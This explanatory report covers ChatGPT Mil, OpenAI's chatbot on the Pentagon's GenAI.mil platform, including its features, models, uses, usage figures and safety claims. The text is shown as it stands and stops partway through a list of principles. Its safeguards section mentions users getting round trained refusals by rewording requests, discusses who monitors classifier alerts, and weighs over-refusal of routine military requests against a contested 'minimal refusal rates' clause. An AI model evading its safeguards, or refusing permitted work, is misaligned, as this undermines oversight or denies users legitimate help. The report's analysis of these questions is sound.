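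Personnel can also keep using consumer tools, which NIPRGPT was partly meant to prevent. The Intercept found signs of military ChatGPT use, but they do not show how often people have entered CUI. An approved chatbot removes much of the reason to take that risk, especially if it works as well as the public one. But the Marine Corps allows GenAI.mil only on government equipment, so Marines can use consumer ChatGPT on their personal phones but not the military version.

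Human error in running a cloud can also expose data. *DoD Cloud Security Requirements*, from the cybersecurity company SecureLayer7, reports that in February 2023 a Microsoft-operated server used by the department was found open to the internet with no password. It had been exposing internal military emails for two weeks. No chatbot was involved, but ChatGPT Mil also depends on people correctly setting up access to a commercial company's cloud.

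Level 5 separation is also meant mainly to keep outsiders out, but most people with access to the platform have no reason to see a particular company's bid or a weak point in a base's fence. The department did not explain in its launch announcement whether users can share their projects and custom GPTs, or how the software would check that a colleague who opens one is allowed to see the files inside.

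## What everyday work is ChatGPT Mil meant to do?

OpenAI and the department built ChatGPT Mil for office work, such as summarizing rules, drafting contracts and reports, filling out forms and comparing supply records. It launched with chat, file uploads, projects, custom GPTs and an offline search tool. Its first model was older than the ones OpenAI already offered the public. The examples of its use published at launch were suggestions from OpenAI and officials, not reports from the clerks and planners it was built for.

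### The launch features

Chat is the simplest feature. A clerk can paste in rough meeting notes, ask for a one-page memo, and then ask for a shorter or more formal version. The model has learned what memos generally look like, but it has no information about the clerk's unit beyond what the clerk provides. If the notes omit a date, the model may leave it blank or invent one.

A clerk can upload a long instruction instead of copying its text into the chat, then ask which paragraphs apply to a small office overseas. GenAI.mil retrieves only the passages that seem relevant, which works well for a narrow question, such as the deadline for a report. This is less dependable for a request to list every requirement in the document, because the model doesn't receive any requirement that the search missed. Going through a long document chapter by chapter reduces that risk.

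Projects keep related files and conversations together. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told DefenseScoop that they were meant for work lasting months. A planner preparing an annual exercise could keep last year's report, this year's guidance and the drafts in one project instead of uploading them again for each question. The planner would need to remove old versions, or an answer might draw on guidance that no longer applies.

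Custom GPTs are for recurring tasks. The same person said that personnel could use ChatGPT Mil to create "reliable models for repeatable workflows", such as filling out travel forms. The user writes standing instructions and attaches reference files, and the software supplies them to the existing model each time rather than training a new one. An experienced clerk can write down how the office wants a form completed, and the assistant will apply those instructions for less experienced colleagues who have access to it. This makes the results more consistent, but a mistake in the instructions will affect every form.

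The last feature, offline search, gives answers with detailed citations and can be refreshed as new information appears. A policy officer who asks about a travel allowance could open the cited paragraph and check whether it supports the answer. But if the department changed the allowance after the last refresh, the answer could cite a real document and still be out of date. OpenAI's source does not specify which documents the tool searches or how often it is refreshed.

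### A feature OpenAI is retiring elsewhere

Custom GPTs may not last long in their current form. On 11 September 2026, eleven days after ChatGPT Mil launched, OpenAI told business customers that it planned to retire custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), customers are to move to plugins, which can combine reusable instructions with connections to other software. On 26 October, OpenAI stopped most business customers from creating new custom GPTs, and it set 11 December as the standard retirement date.

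OpenAI exempted FedRAMP workspaces, which are for government customers, from the October cutoff. It is unclear whether ChatGPT Mil counts as one, or whether the exemption also covers the later retirement. OpenAI could keep custom GPTs in its military product for years, but an office about to build dozens of them would be wise to save their instructions and reference files elsewhere, so it can rebuild the GPTs as plugins or on another chatbot.

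The department said in its launch announcement that more features would follow, but did not name them. That autumn, public ChatGPT gained several features that would suit staff work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list audio uploads, which can turn a recorded meeting into notes, and a tool for editing slides with colleagues. They also describe "dots", agents that keep working on a goal between conversations. Neither OpenAI nor the department has said whether ChatGPT Mil will get any of these. Features that connect to email or act without supervision would probably need more security review than a chat window.

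### An older, mid-sized model

ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra. Even on launch day, OpenAI was wrong to call the promised replacement, GPT-5.6 Terra, "our most advanced model". In June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had described Sol as the flagship of the GPT-5.6 series and Terra as "a balanced model for everyday work" that performed about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

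The name "GPT-5.4 Terra" is also puzzling. According to Box (2026), a file-storage company that offers OpenAI's models to its customers, Terra roughly corresponds to the "mini" tier in earlier GPT-5 families. The source may have used the name for either the mini version of GPT-5.4 or the standard one. A mini model is usually cheaper and less capable than the standard model of the same generation.

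ChatGPT Mil probably launched with an older model because of its preparation schedule. Work on it began in February, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 broadly until 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform* reported that GPT-5.4 had reached federal users through Amazon's government cloud in June. GPT-5.6 Terra followed on 24 August, a week before ChatGPT Mil launched, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT Mil runs on Amazon's cloud, but the dates suggest that the newer model arrived too late for the department to finish its checks before launch.

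There is no public confirmation that the promised upgrade has happened. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, part of a new generation of models, on 3 September, three days after ChatGPT Mil launched (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In October it made GPT-6 models the standard in public chat, including a small one, GPT-6 Luna, for free users. GPT-6.1 Terra, the successor in ChatGPT Mil's model tier, began reaching paying customers on 26 October.

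As of early December, OpenAI's newest public models are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Even with the promised upgrade, ChatGPT Mil would be a generation behind and lack the most capable tier.

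That gap probably matters little for summarizing a five-page memo. It matters more for long jobs in which a model has to plan, use other software and check its own work. OpenAI emphasizes such jobs for its newest models, but ChatGPT Mil's launch features did not include tools for operating other software, so a newer model alone would not let it do them.

Cost may be another reason to use a mid-sized model. At the prices Rojas gives, OpenAI charges developers four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol. A service for up to 3 million people could become expensive if every request to fix a paragraph went to the most powerful model.

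### Suggested uses, from forms to disasters

The table lists the main suggested tasks. OpenAI and its officials named these tasks but mostly did not specify the exact documents, so the inputs and outputs are examples of how each task might work.

| Work | What goes in | What comes out | Who suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Supply and maintenance updates | A list of places where they disagree | An OpenAI official |
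| Transport | A list of cargo, destinations and dates | Draft transport requirements | An OpenAI official |
| Contracting | Notes on what a unit needs, and an earlier contract | A draft description of the work, or comments on a colleague's draft | OpenAI |
| Policy | A new instruction and the one it replaces | A summary of what changed | OpenAI |
| Compliance | A regulation | A checklist for an inspection | OpenAI |
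| Travel | The dates, places and purpose of a trip | Text for each part of the form | A person familiar with the work at OpenAI |
| Disaster response | Requests for help and lists of available units | A draft plan for allocating them | An OpenAI official |

Policy summaries are perhaps the easiest to check, because the reader can compare them with the original document. Contract drafts need more care because they can look complete while citing a clause that does not apply. A contracting officer who misses the mistake may have to amend the contract later.

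OpenAI's source also gave DefenseScoop the example of "responding to contracting opportunities". This is an odd task for the Pentagon, which usually publishes such opportunities for companies to respond to. The source may have meant answering bidders' questions. Contractors can also log in to GenAI.mil, but using a government tool to write their own bids would raise questions of fairness.

For travel, a custom GPT could ask for missing details and warn a traveler that a hotel costs more than the allowance in its reference files. The traveler would probably still have to copy the GPT's text into the official travel system and submit it there, because the department did not say at launch that the two were connected.

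The most ambitious suggestion was for Northern Command, the military headquarters that defends the United States and supports civilian agencies in emergencies. An OpenAI official told Nextgov that its staff might use ChatGPT Mil to plan, allocate resources, or work with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) on disaster response. After a hurricane, for example, a planner could upload FEMA's requests for generators and helicopters and reports of what nearby units have. The chatbot could then draft a table that matches requests to units and marks the requests that no unit can meet.

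Conditions change by the hour in a disaster, so the draft would only be as current as the last upload. FEMA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and the launch announcement did not say that FEMA staff could use ChatGPT Mil, so the planner would probably have to share the results with them another way. An officer would also have to confirm that each helicopter was available before promising it.

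"Planning", the vaguest item on the department's list, could mean scheduling a training course or preparing a military operation. When NOTUS asked which activities the term covered, a Pentagon official replied only that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information (*Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*).

### A worked example from logistics

The logistics suggestions are the most specific. The OpenAI official mentioned staff at the combatant commands and the Joint Staff's logistics directorate, which advises the military's top leaders on supply and transport. The official said the directorate might use the tool to simplify paperwork.

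In this invented example, a repair unit needs ten water pumps for its trucks next month. The supply list shows 12 in stock, but according to the maintenance log, mechanics have already fitted four of those to trucks, which would leave only eight. A clerk uploads both records to ChatGPT Mil and asks whether they agree.

The assistant flags a gap of four pumps, suggests that nobody updated the supply list after the repairs, and recommends ordering two more. The clerk checks the storeroom and counts nine pumps. A mechanic had canceled one of the four repairs and put the pump back without correcting the log. Both the supply list and the log were wrong, and the unit needs to order only one pump.

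The assistant was right that the lists disagreed, but its explanation was a guess based on two incomplete records. Only the count in the storeroom could show how many pumps there were. The unit would have been one pump short if the clerk had trusted the supply list, and would have bought one too many if the clerk had followed the assistant's advice.

The clerk could have found the same gap with a spreadsheet formula if both lists used the same part numbers. A language model is more useful when the records are messy, for instance when one list has a formal part name and the other has a mechanic's note like "new H2O pump, truck 7". But it can also match the wrong parts, because two pumps with similar names may fit different engines. The clerk should therefore ask the assistant for a list of the lines it matched and check that list before looking at the totals.

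Once the figures are right, the clerk could ask ChatGPT Mil to draft a transport requirement stating what has to move, how much it weighs, where it is going and when it must arrive. The clerk should supply the weight from an official source, since a model may make up a plausible number if it isn't given one. The department did not describe any link between ChatGPT Mil and its supply databases at launch, so the clerk may also have to correct the supply records by hand.

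### Personnel work and personal data

Human resources, one of the fields OpenAI's source suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez, suits the platform less well because most personnel files are about named people, and the Navy's ban on personal data was reportedly still in place at launch.

Under a strict ban, a personnel office could still use ChatGPT Mil for work that is not about specific people. The office could upload the leave policy and get a plain-language guide for new arrivals, or turn a list of duties into a job announcement. It could also produce blank templates, checklists for people changing posts, and standard replies to common questions about pay.

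Personnel could do some work about individuals by removing identifying details. A clerk could draft an award recommendation for "Sergeant A" and add the name afterward in a word processor. This takes extra time and does not always hide who the person is. In a small unit, a reference to the only dentist on the base would identify that person even without a name.

The November guide for Marines describes a looser rule that allows many kinds of personal data, which makes the human resources suggestion much more realistic. Under that rule, a clerk could upload a named sergeant's list of achievements and get a draft evaluation, or compare a roster with training records to find people whose certificates are about to expire.

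Health records are still off limits, so the clerk could not ask ChatGPT Mil to summarize medical files to see who is fit to deploy. The rule is harder to apply to documents that only partly concern health. A supervisor's evaluation notes might mention that the sergeant missed two months after surgery, and the clerk would have to decide whether to remove that sentence before uploading the notes.

### How it compares with Gemini and Grok

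The department emphasized slightly different things when it announced each of the three chatbots on GenAI.mil. The table covers what the department and OpenAI's source described at each launch. Google's description dates from December 2025, so its product may have changed since.

| | ChatGPT Mil | Gemini for Government | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses described | Planning, policy, logistics and administration | Writing, analysis and multi-step "agentic" tasks | Market research for purchasing, and supply chains |
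| Finding information | Offline search with citations | Search of uploaded files, and answers based on Google Search | No search tool described |
| Reusing earlier work | Projects and custom GPTs | No equivalent described | Persistent projects and "playbooks" |
| Choosing how long it reasons | No setting described | No setting described | Auto, Fast and Expert modes |

The clearest practical difference between ChatGPT Mil and Gemini is in search. Gemini's connection to Google Search suits questions about the outside world, such as a company's recent history, while ChatGPT Mil's offline search seems better suited to questions about a known set of documents. ChatGPT Mil overlaps more with Grok. The department recommends both for logistics. Grok's playbooks, which the department said would "capture and scale institutional knowledge", seem to serve much the same purpose as custom GPTs.

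Gemini's list of strengths comes partly from the chatbot itself. Lopez reported in December that when someone asked it how it would help the department, it replied that it could refine documents, process satellite images and check computer code for security problems. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can be wrong about its own abilities.

None of the three launch announcements included test results on military paperwork. All three products have the same security approval, so, as eWeek noted, the approval is not enough to decide which model to use. An office could test the chatbots by giving each one the same ten old documents and comparing the results with what its staff produced at the time. Asking a second chatbot can also expose a mistake, but two models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar text.

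Before the official announcement, one anonymous defense official said they preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. This was the closest thing to a user review at launch, but it is unclear whether the official had used ChatGPT Mil or another version of ChatGPT.

NIPRGPT offers better evidence, since its users drafted letters and background papers. That use makes the writing tasks on OpenAI's list believable, but it provides little evidence about more complicated tasks, such as reconciling supply records or allocating disaster relief.

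Some personnel were also learning to build AI agents. An Air Force captain from the CDAO taught sailors in Hawaii how to do so on 21 July 2026, according to a photo caption that Nextgov published. ChatGPT Mil launched six weeks later, so the sailors were presumably practicing with another product. The department now offers free live and on-demand training for each of the three chatbots.

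## How widely is it used, and does it save time?

By late September 2026, about 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to a senior Pentagon official. There is no known count for ChatGPT Mil alone. Officials say the platform saves a lot of time, but their evidence is a handful of anecdotes from the months when Gemini was its only chatbot.

### The official counts

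Most of the public figures come from officials' remarks at conferences. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the platform, gave two of these figures on 12 June, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* and *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reported earlier totals. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) took another from a Pentagon LinkedIn post, and the CDAO (2026) published its own in late June. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026) and Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported the September figures.

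| Date | Figure | What it counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department | Michael, at the Hudson Institute |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date | A Pentagon official, to DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, in DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, with no further definition | Michael's office, in CDO Magazine |
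| 12 June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Michael, at the Hudson Institute |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the platform | CDAO |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, with no further definition | Kelley |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | Users when ChatGPT Mil launched | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Personnel who "have used" the platform | James Mazol, Michael's deputy, in Harper |
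| 24 September (report) | More than 2 million | Users in one week | The Pentagon's top AI officer, in Graham |

Most of these figures count unique users, meaning people who have used the service at least once. Someone who opened GenAI.mil only once, in December 2025, would still be in the September total, so that number can only rise. A count of daily users, which can fall, shows how many people use the service habitually.

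Michael blurred the difference in June when he said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". The Next Web reported this as 1.5 million daily users. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quoted the same remark but described the 1.5 million only as people who use the platform.

The figure was almost certainly the number of people who had ever used it. Eleven days later, the CDAO gave a similar total for personnel who "have used" GenAI.mil. In September, Mazol estimated that only about half a million were "power users", who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day".

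The volume of use also suggests that the average user turns to the platform only occasionally. By May, it had processed 57 million prompts, or about 44 for each of its 1.3 million users since December. Users had also uploaded 6.9 million documents, about five each.

### An uncertain starting point and a conflicting finish

Michael used 80,000 as the baseline for the department's progress since December 2025. Mazol gave the same number for the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. At either date, the figure does not fit well with the roughly 700,000 people who had used the Air Force's NIPRGPT by the time it closed.

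The 80,000 figure may have covered only commercial products, as *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) described it, or it may have counted regular users. In either case, the 1,775 percent increase in that headline compares two different things. The June total was a little more than double NIPRGPT's 700,000.

The September figures also conflict, because a platform with 1.7 million users in total cannot have more than 2 million in one week. The total may have been out of date, since officials had been giving roughly the same number since early July. The weekly figure could also have counted visits or accounts instead of people. Until the department explains how it counted, the 2 million figure is weak evidence of a surge after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

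Officials also disagree about the size of the workforce. Mazol put it at 3 million, which would mean that 57 percent had used the platform by September. Michael put it at 3.5 million, which would make the share 49 percent. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he did not expect everyone to use the platform, because "we have a lot of mechanics".

Companies have sometimes treated everyone with access as a user. In February, OpenAI described GenAI.mil as "used by" 3 million people, although the department was then counting about 1.1 million users. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, likewise said a new Gemini model had become available "for 3 million users".

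The platform totals are weak evidence of how widely ChatGPT Mil is used. Mazol gave his figure of half a million power users three weeks after ChatGPT Mil launched, and those people could have been using any of the three chatbots. Many had probably become power users with Gemini. The department evidently records prompts, uploads and agent sessions, so it could probably publish the number of weekly users for each chatbot.

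### An instruction to use AI every day

The department strongly encouraged its personnel to log in. In his launch message, Hegseth said that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. Posters showed him pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam, with the words "I want YOU to use AI".

In April, Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were under pressure to use it. Staff also had more work, because many colleagues had left under a resignation program and the war with Iran was affecting most of the department almost daily.

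High user totals therefore partly reflect obedience, since people who open a tool because the secretary told them to may not find it useful. Mazol's estimate of daily users is better evidence of usefulness, because someone who only wanted to comply could have logged in once and stopped. The estimate also means that only about one person in six was fully following Hegseth's instruction nine months after he gave it.

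### Mixed reviews from the first users

A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that some staff first thought the launch pop-up might be a hack. In the following days, the outlet interviewed a small group of current and former personnel, most of them anonymously because they did not have permission to speak. They could try only Gemini, but they gave more detail about ordinary use than most officials have since.

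An infantry corporal was among the most enthusiastic users. The corporal outlined standard operating procedures (written instructions for routine tasks) and asked the chatbot to fill them in. The chatbot added points the corporal had not considered, and superiors praised the result. The corporal still thought it essential to proofread and check everything.

A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results acceptable but generic, without the terms used in military doctrine. Others had tried it for award recommendations, emails, memos and performance reviews. The senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the Army had received, if not the best.

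Some personnel refused to use the tool. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said the department had "shoved" it "into our face" without training or answers to people's concerns. The leader planned not to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for and how to do them. Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether companies would train models on them.

A defense official said that people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which was about to close. The official also objected that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default, which could bring unreliable material into military documents. Users could turn this off, but the official doubted that a beginner would know to look for the setting. Google said only that the platform could look up information in several kinds of media, and pointed to a document on how it selected sources.

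### Training came later

The platform opened without formal training. Even experienced users told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon should provide it, as it does for most military equipment.

By June, 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long course with Google, and others were on a waiting list, Michael said at the Hudson Institute. That was about one in 30 of the people who had used the platform. Michael took the waiting list as a sign that people wanted to learn, but it also meant that the department had given people the tool faster than it could train them to use it.

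Dan Patt, the event's host, asked Michael about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots sometimes make. Michael answered that there were "risks in everything" and that the department had clear policies, which he compared to the rules for using a web browser. Such rules can forbid certain searches, but they do not help a clerk notice that a fluent summary has left out a requirement.

The department now has courses for all three chatbots. Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution study which found that staff shortages and a risk-averse culture had slowed the adoption of AI in federal agencies. The study was based partly on interviews with technologists at eight agencies. Agencies with little money for training often end up with frustrated or unprepared staff.

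### A 200-hour report in five hours

The most precise claim about time saved concerns reports to Congress. At the Hudson Institute, Michael described loading papers into the platform and having it draft "a congressional report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". Michael said the job took five hours with AI.

The figures were more an illustration than a measurement. Michael was speaking in the voice of an employee who had just discovered what the tool could do, and did not name a report, an office or any record of the hours. Michael said the department conducts case studies of how people use the platform, but did not attribute the figures to one.

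It is also unclear what the five hours include. Staff have to gather the material for such a report, check the facts and get approval from their superiors. If the five hours cover only the first draft, and checking and approval took another 60, the saving would be 135 hours instead of 195.

Glassman had told a similar story in April. A short-staffed team had to write a report for Congress, and Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they returned with what they called "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report or say how long earlier editions had taken. The team was also judging its own work, so its praise is not independent evidence of quality.

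Even if Michael's figures are right, reports to Congress are a small part of the department's work. Rogelberg cites Government Accountability Office data showing that Congress required about 1,400 of them in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If AI saved 195 hours on each of 1,400 reports, the department would gain 273,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 130 full-time employees in a workforce of about 3 million. A large overall gain would have to come from more common tasks, such as emails, forms and reviews.

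### Other claims of time saved

In its June announcement, the CDAO wrote that people had used GenAI.mil to cut "many tasks from months to days". It did not name the tasks or publish any data. It also wrote that GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents, often reduced research "from months down to hours". GAMECHANGER began as a separate product and moved to GenAI.mil only that month, so its savings are not evidence that the chatbots save time.

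Michael also wants AI to speed up the writing of military orders. He told the Hudson audience that producing orders in a conflict takes several weeks and "tons of paper", and that the aim was to do it in an hour. This was a goal for a wider set of AI projects, not a result from GenAI.mil.

An Army corps is also said to have written an order in six weeks instead of six to nine months, but the origin of this claim is unclear. The closest documented account is in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The task force placed technical experts with the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division. Michael's office wrote on LinkedIn that the experts were there to cut workflows "from days to minutes". Collins does not report which workflows they worked on, or how much time they saved on an order.

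An Army contracting brigade has given a more concrete example, though without figures. On 8 April 2026 it introduced three AI agents built on GenAI.mil, according to *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* from DVIDS, the military's media service. One helps with market research reports, another drafts statements of the work a contractor must do, and the third reviews those statements. The brigade says the agents speed up writing and improve the documents, and other contracting offices can copy and adapt the agents' instructions.

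Glassman said in April that personnel had created 100,000 agents in about two weeks, but that count doesn't show whether the agents save time. By May, there had been about 870,000 agent sessions on the platform, an average of fewer than nine for each of those 100,000 agents. A few agents may be in constant use while most go unused after a trial.

All these claims predate 31 August 2026, so those about chatbots concern Gemini. Similar tasks might go faster or slower with ChatGPT Mil, which has a different model and different tools.

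### How to measure the time saved

Glassman told DefenseScoop that there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. His argument is reasonable for the department as a whole, where many things change at once, but less convincing for a single task that hundreds of offices repeat every week.

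A sound test could start with such a task, for example drafting award recommendations. Researchers would record how long it took without AI, then randomly choose which offices used a chatbot. Random selection matters because volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic and skilled than their colleagues, so they would probably save more time than average. Rogelberg cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand.

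Because GenAI.mil is already open to everyone, researchers may struggle to find an office without AI. The department could instead use a lottery to decide who leaves the waiting list for training first, so that researchers could compare people who had taken the course with people still waiting. To learn about ChatGPT Mil in particular, they could assign different chatbots to similar offices.

A test of time savings would have to measure the time until someone approved the finished document, including time spent writing prompts, checking facts and fixing mistakes. Reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI would then grade them. Otherwise, an office could appear to save time by producing worse work or leaving someone else to correct it.

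Researchers would also need to track what people did with the time they saved. Analysts cited by Rogelberg found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day, but overall productivity rose little or not at all. They blamed this on low adoption.

The cost of running the models also offsets some of the value of the time they save. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the spread of AI "scares me, mainly because of capacity", according to Harper. To reduce that cost, Stanley wanted models no larger than each job required.

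The Navy has begun looking for better evidence. According to a notice alongside Collins's article, by July 2026 it had introduced an AI Efficiency Challenge, which uses a four-step method to document productivity gains. The challenge may attract the offices with the best results, so its entries may not show how much AI helps a typical clerk.

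## What does OpenAI mean by a "safety-forward" deployment?

OpenAI used the phrase "safety-forward" in the last line of its February 2026 post about bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but did not define it there. The post promised safeguards in the model and the platform, protection for military data, and support for "all lawful uses". Of these promises, data protection has the most public evidence. OpenAI has not listed ChatGPT Mil's safeguards, said who runs them or published how often the chatbot refuses a request. Its National Security Principles, from July, are more detailed, but they mostly concern decisions with higher stakes than administrative work.

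### Four claims from February

OpenAI dated the post 9 February, almost seven months before ChatGPT Mil went live. The company was describing a product it planned to build, which no one had yet tested in use.

| Claim | What would count as evidence | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "at the model and platform level" | A list of them, the name of whoever runs them, and test results for the military version | No list or test results |
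| Military data kept apart and not used to train public or commercial models | The contract's data terms, and an outside audit | The level 5 accreditation, and OpenAI's promise about training |
| Support for "all lawful uses" | The contract, and a record of which lawful requests the chatbot turns down | Press reports that the department insisted on the term |
| Government work that is "safety-forward" | A definition, and cases in which OpenAI delayed or changed a project for safety reasons | No definition, and one case in OpenAI's own words |

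The first claim is narrower than it looks, because OpenAI wrote that the safeguards were there "to promote robustness and reliability within the embedded system itself". A chatbot that keeps working and behaves consistently is robust and reliable, but it could still help with something harmful. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI mentioned "built-in safety controls" without giving an example.

The third claim is also hard to reconcile with strict safeguards. A military can lawfully design a weapon or choose a target. If ChatGPT Mil refuses to help with such work, it does not support every lawful use. If it helps, it probably has looser limits than consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI may have meant only that the contract permits all lawful uses, even if the model sometimes declines.

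The one case of caution concerns classified work. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had at first held back from a classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready. It reached a classified deal on 27 February, 18 days after the "safety-forward" post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called that deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

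### Safeguards in the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are built into the model during training. The developer rewards the model for refusing certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and for answering ordinary ones. The resulting behavior is stored in the model's weights, so it remains when the model is moved to a government cloud. Because it is a tendency rather than a fixed rule, users can sometimes get around it by rewording the request.

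OpenAI (2026) described this layer in a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, saying it builds principles such as human safety, human rights and human control into its models' behavior. The details are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to act.

Platform-level safeguards include the software around the model and the work of the people who run it. For example, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can screen each prompt and reply and block those that look dangerous. Operators can also limit who logs in, keep records and suspend people who misuse the service. GenAI.mil has at least one such control, its smart-card login.

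Neither OpenAI nor the department has said whether ChatGPT Mil has such classifiers, or who would update them, read their alerts and decide how to respond. If OpenAI's employees read the alerts, they would see sensitive military text and need the background checks that level 5 requires. If the department's staff read them, the department would be monitoring itself, and OpenAI might never learn that someone had misused its product.

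OpenAI says that in its classified deployment it runs the "safety stack", meaning all these layers together, and updates the classifiers itself. It also promised to involve security-cleared researchers and not to supply models with their "guardrails off". These promises may not extend to ChatGPT Mil, because OpenAI said in February that its GenAI.mil agreement covered only unclassified use on that platform. Any expansion would need a new or modified agreement.

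The letter to Amnesty does not settle the matter either. OpenAI wrote that it "will incorporate" technical guardrails to refuse, limit or redirect prohibited requests, and that embedded staff would provide oversight, but it was describing its work with the department in general and did not mention GenAI.mil.

The extra security functions that Nextgov reported may not be safety measures. Security mostly means keeping out intruders and protecting data, while safety also covers what the model will do for a legitimate user.

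### Does it refuse less than consumer ChatGPT?

Two news reports from the week of OpenAI's announcement seem to disagree. One of them, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), reports that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails, so it could still refuse some prompts.

*Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* (Jeans and Seetharaman, Reuters, 2026) gave a different impression. It reported that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions for GenAI.mil, although some guardrails remained.

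Both reports could be right if "user restrictions" meant OpenAI's written rules for customers, which the company could have waived without changing the model's training. Albergotti wrote that OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term, so it could not impose its own view of acceptable use. By that account, Google and xAI had gone further and removed some restrictions in their models. But both reports came out when work on ChatGPT Mil was just beginning, so the finished product may differ from what their sources expected.

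In September, documents from a lawsuit showed that the department had wanted fewer refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published a clause from an update to OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. The clause listed work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

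OpenAI and the department deny that the clause took effect. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department and that OpenAI had rejected the wording. A department spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

The government's account of the clause changed. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the clause was in the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final one. When the article came out on 8 September, neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI had released the correct text. The 27 February version has a section with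 the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it.

The denials are specific and on the record, so the clause is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. But OpenAI says the department proposed the clause, which makes it good evidence of what the department asked for. The article does not connect "Mission Models" with ChatGPT Mil.

A low refusal rate could also be harmless, because safeguards designed for the public can block ordinary military requests. A clerk who asks for help with paperwork for a shipment of artillery shells, for example, might set off a filter meant to stop bomb makers. But Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The contract paperwork did not specify which requests the department wanted the models to stop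 refusing, so either reading is possible.

Testing ChatGPT Mil and consumer ChatGPT on the same requests would answer much of this. The outlet asked consumer ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and it declined. Testers could give both versions that request and a few hundred others, including routine ones that mention weapons. The results would show whether the military version refuses less often, and whether the additional requests it accepts are dangerous or are harmless ones that the consumer version refuses by mistake. Neither OpenAI nor the department has published such a test.

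### The National Security Principles

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its work with militaries, intelligence agencies and police. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) states that they apply to current and future partnerships, "including our existing work with the Department of War". That covers the GenAI.mil project, which was already under way. OpenAI staff from several teams drew up the principles with David Kris, whom OpenAI called a leading national security expert. Kris helped run the process and gave an independent opinion, which the announcement did not include.

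OpenAI set out four principles:

1. It supports government uses of AI that benefit people.
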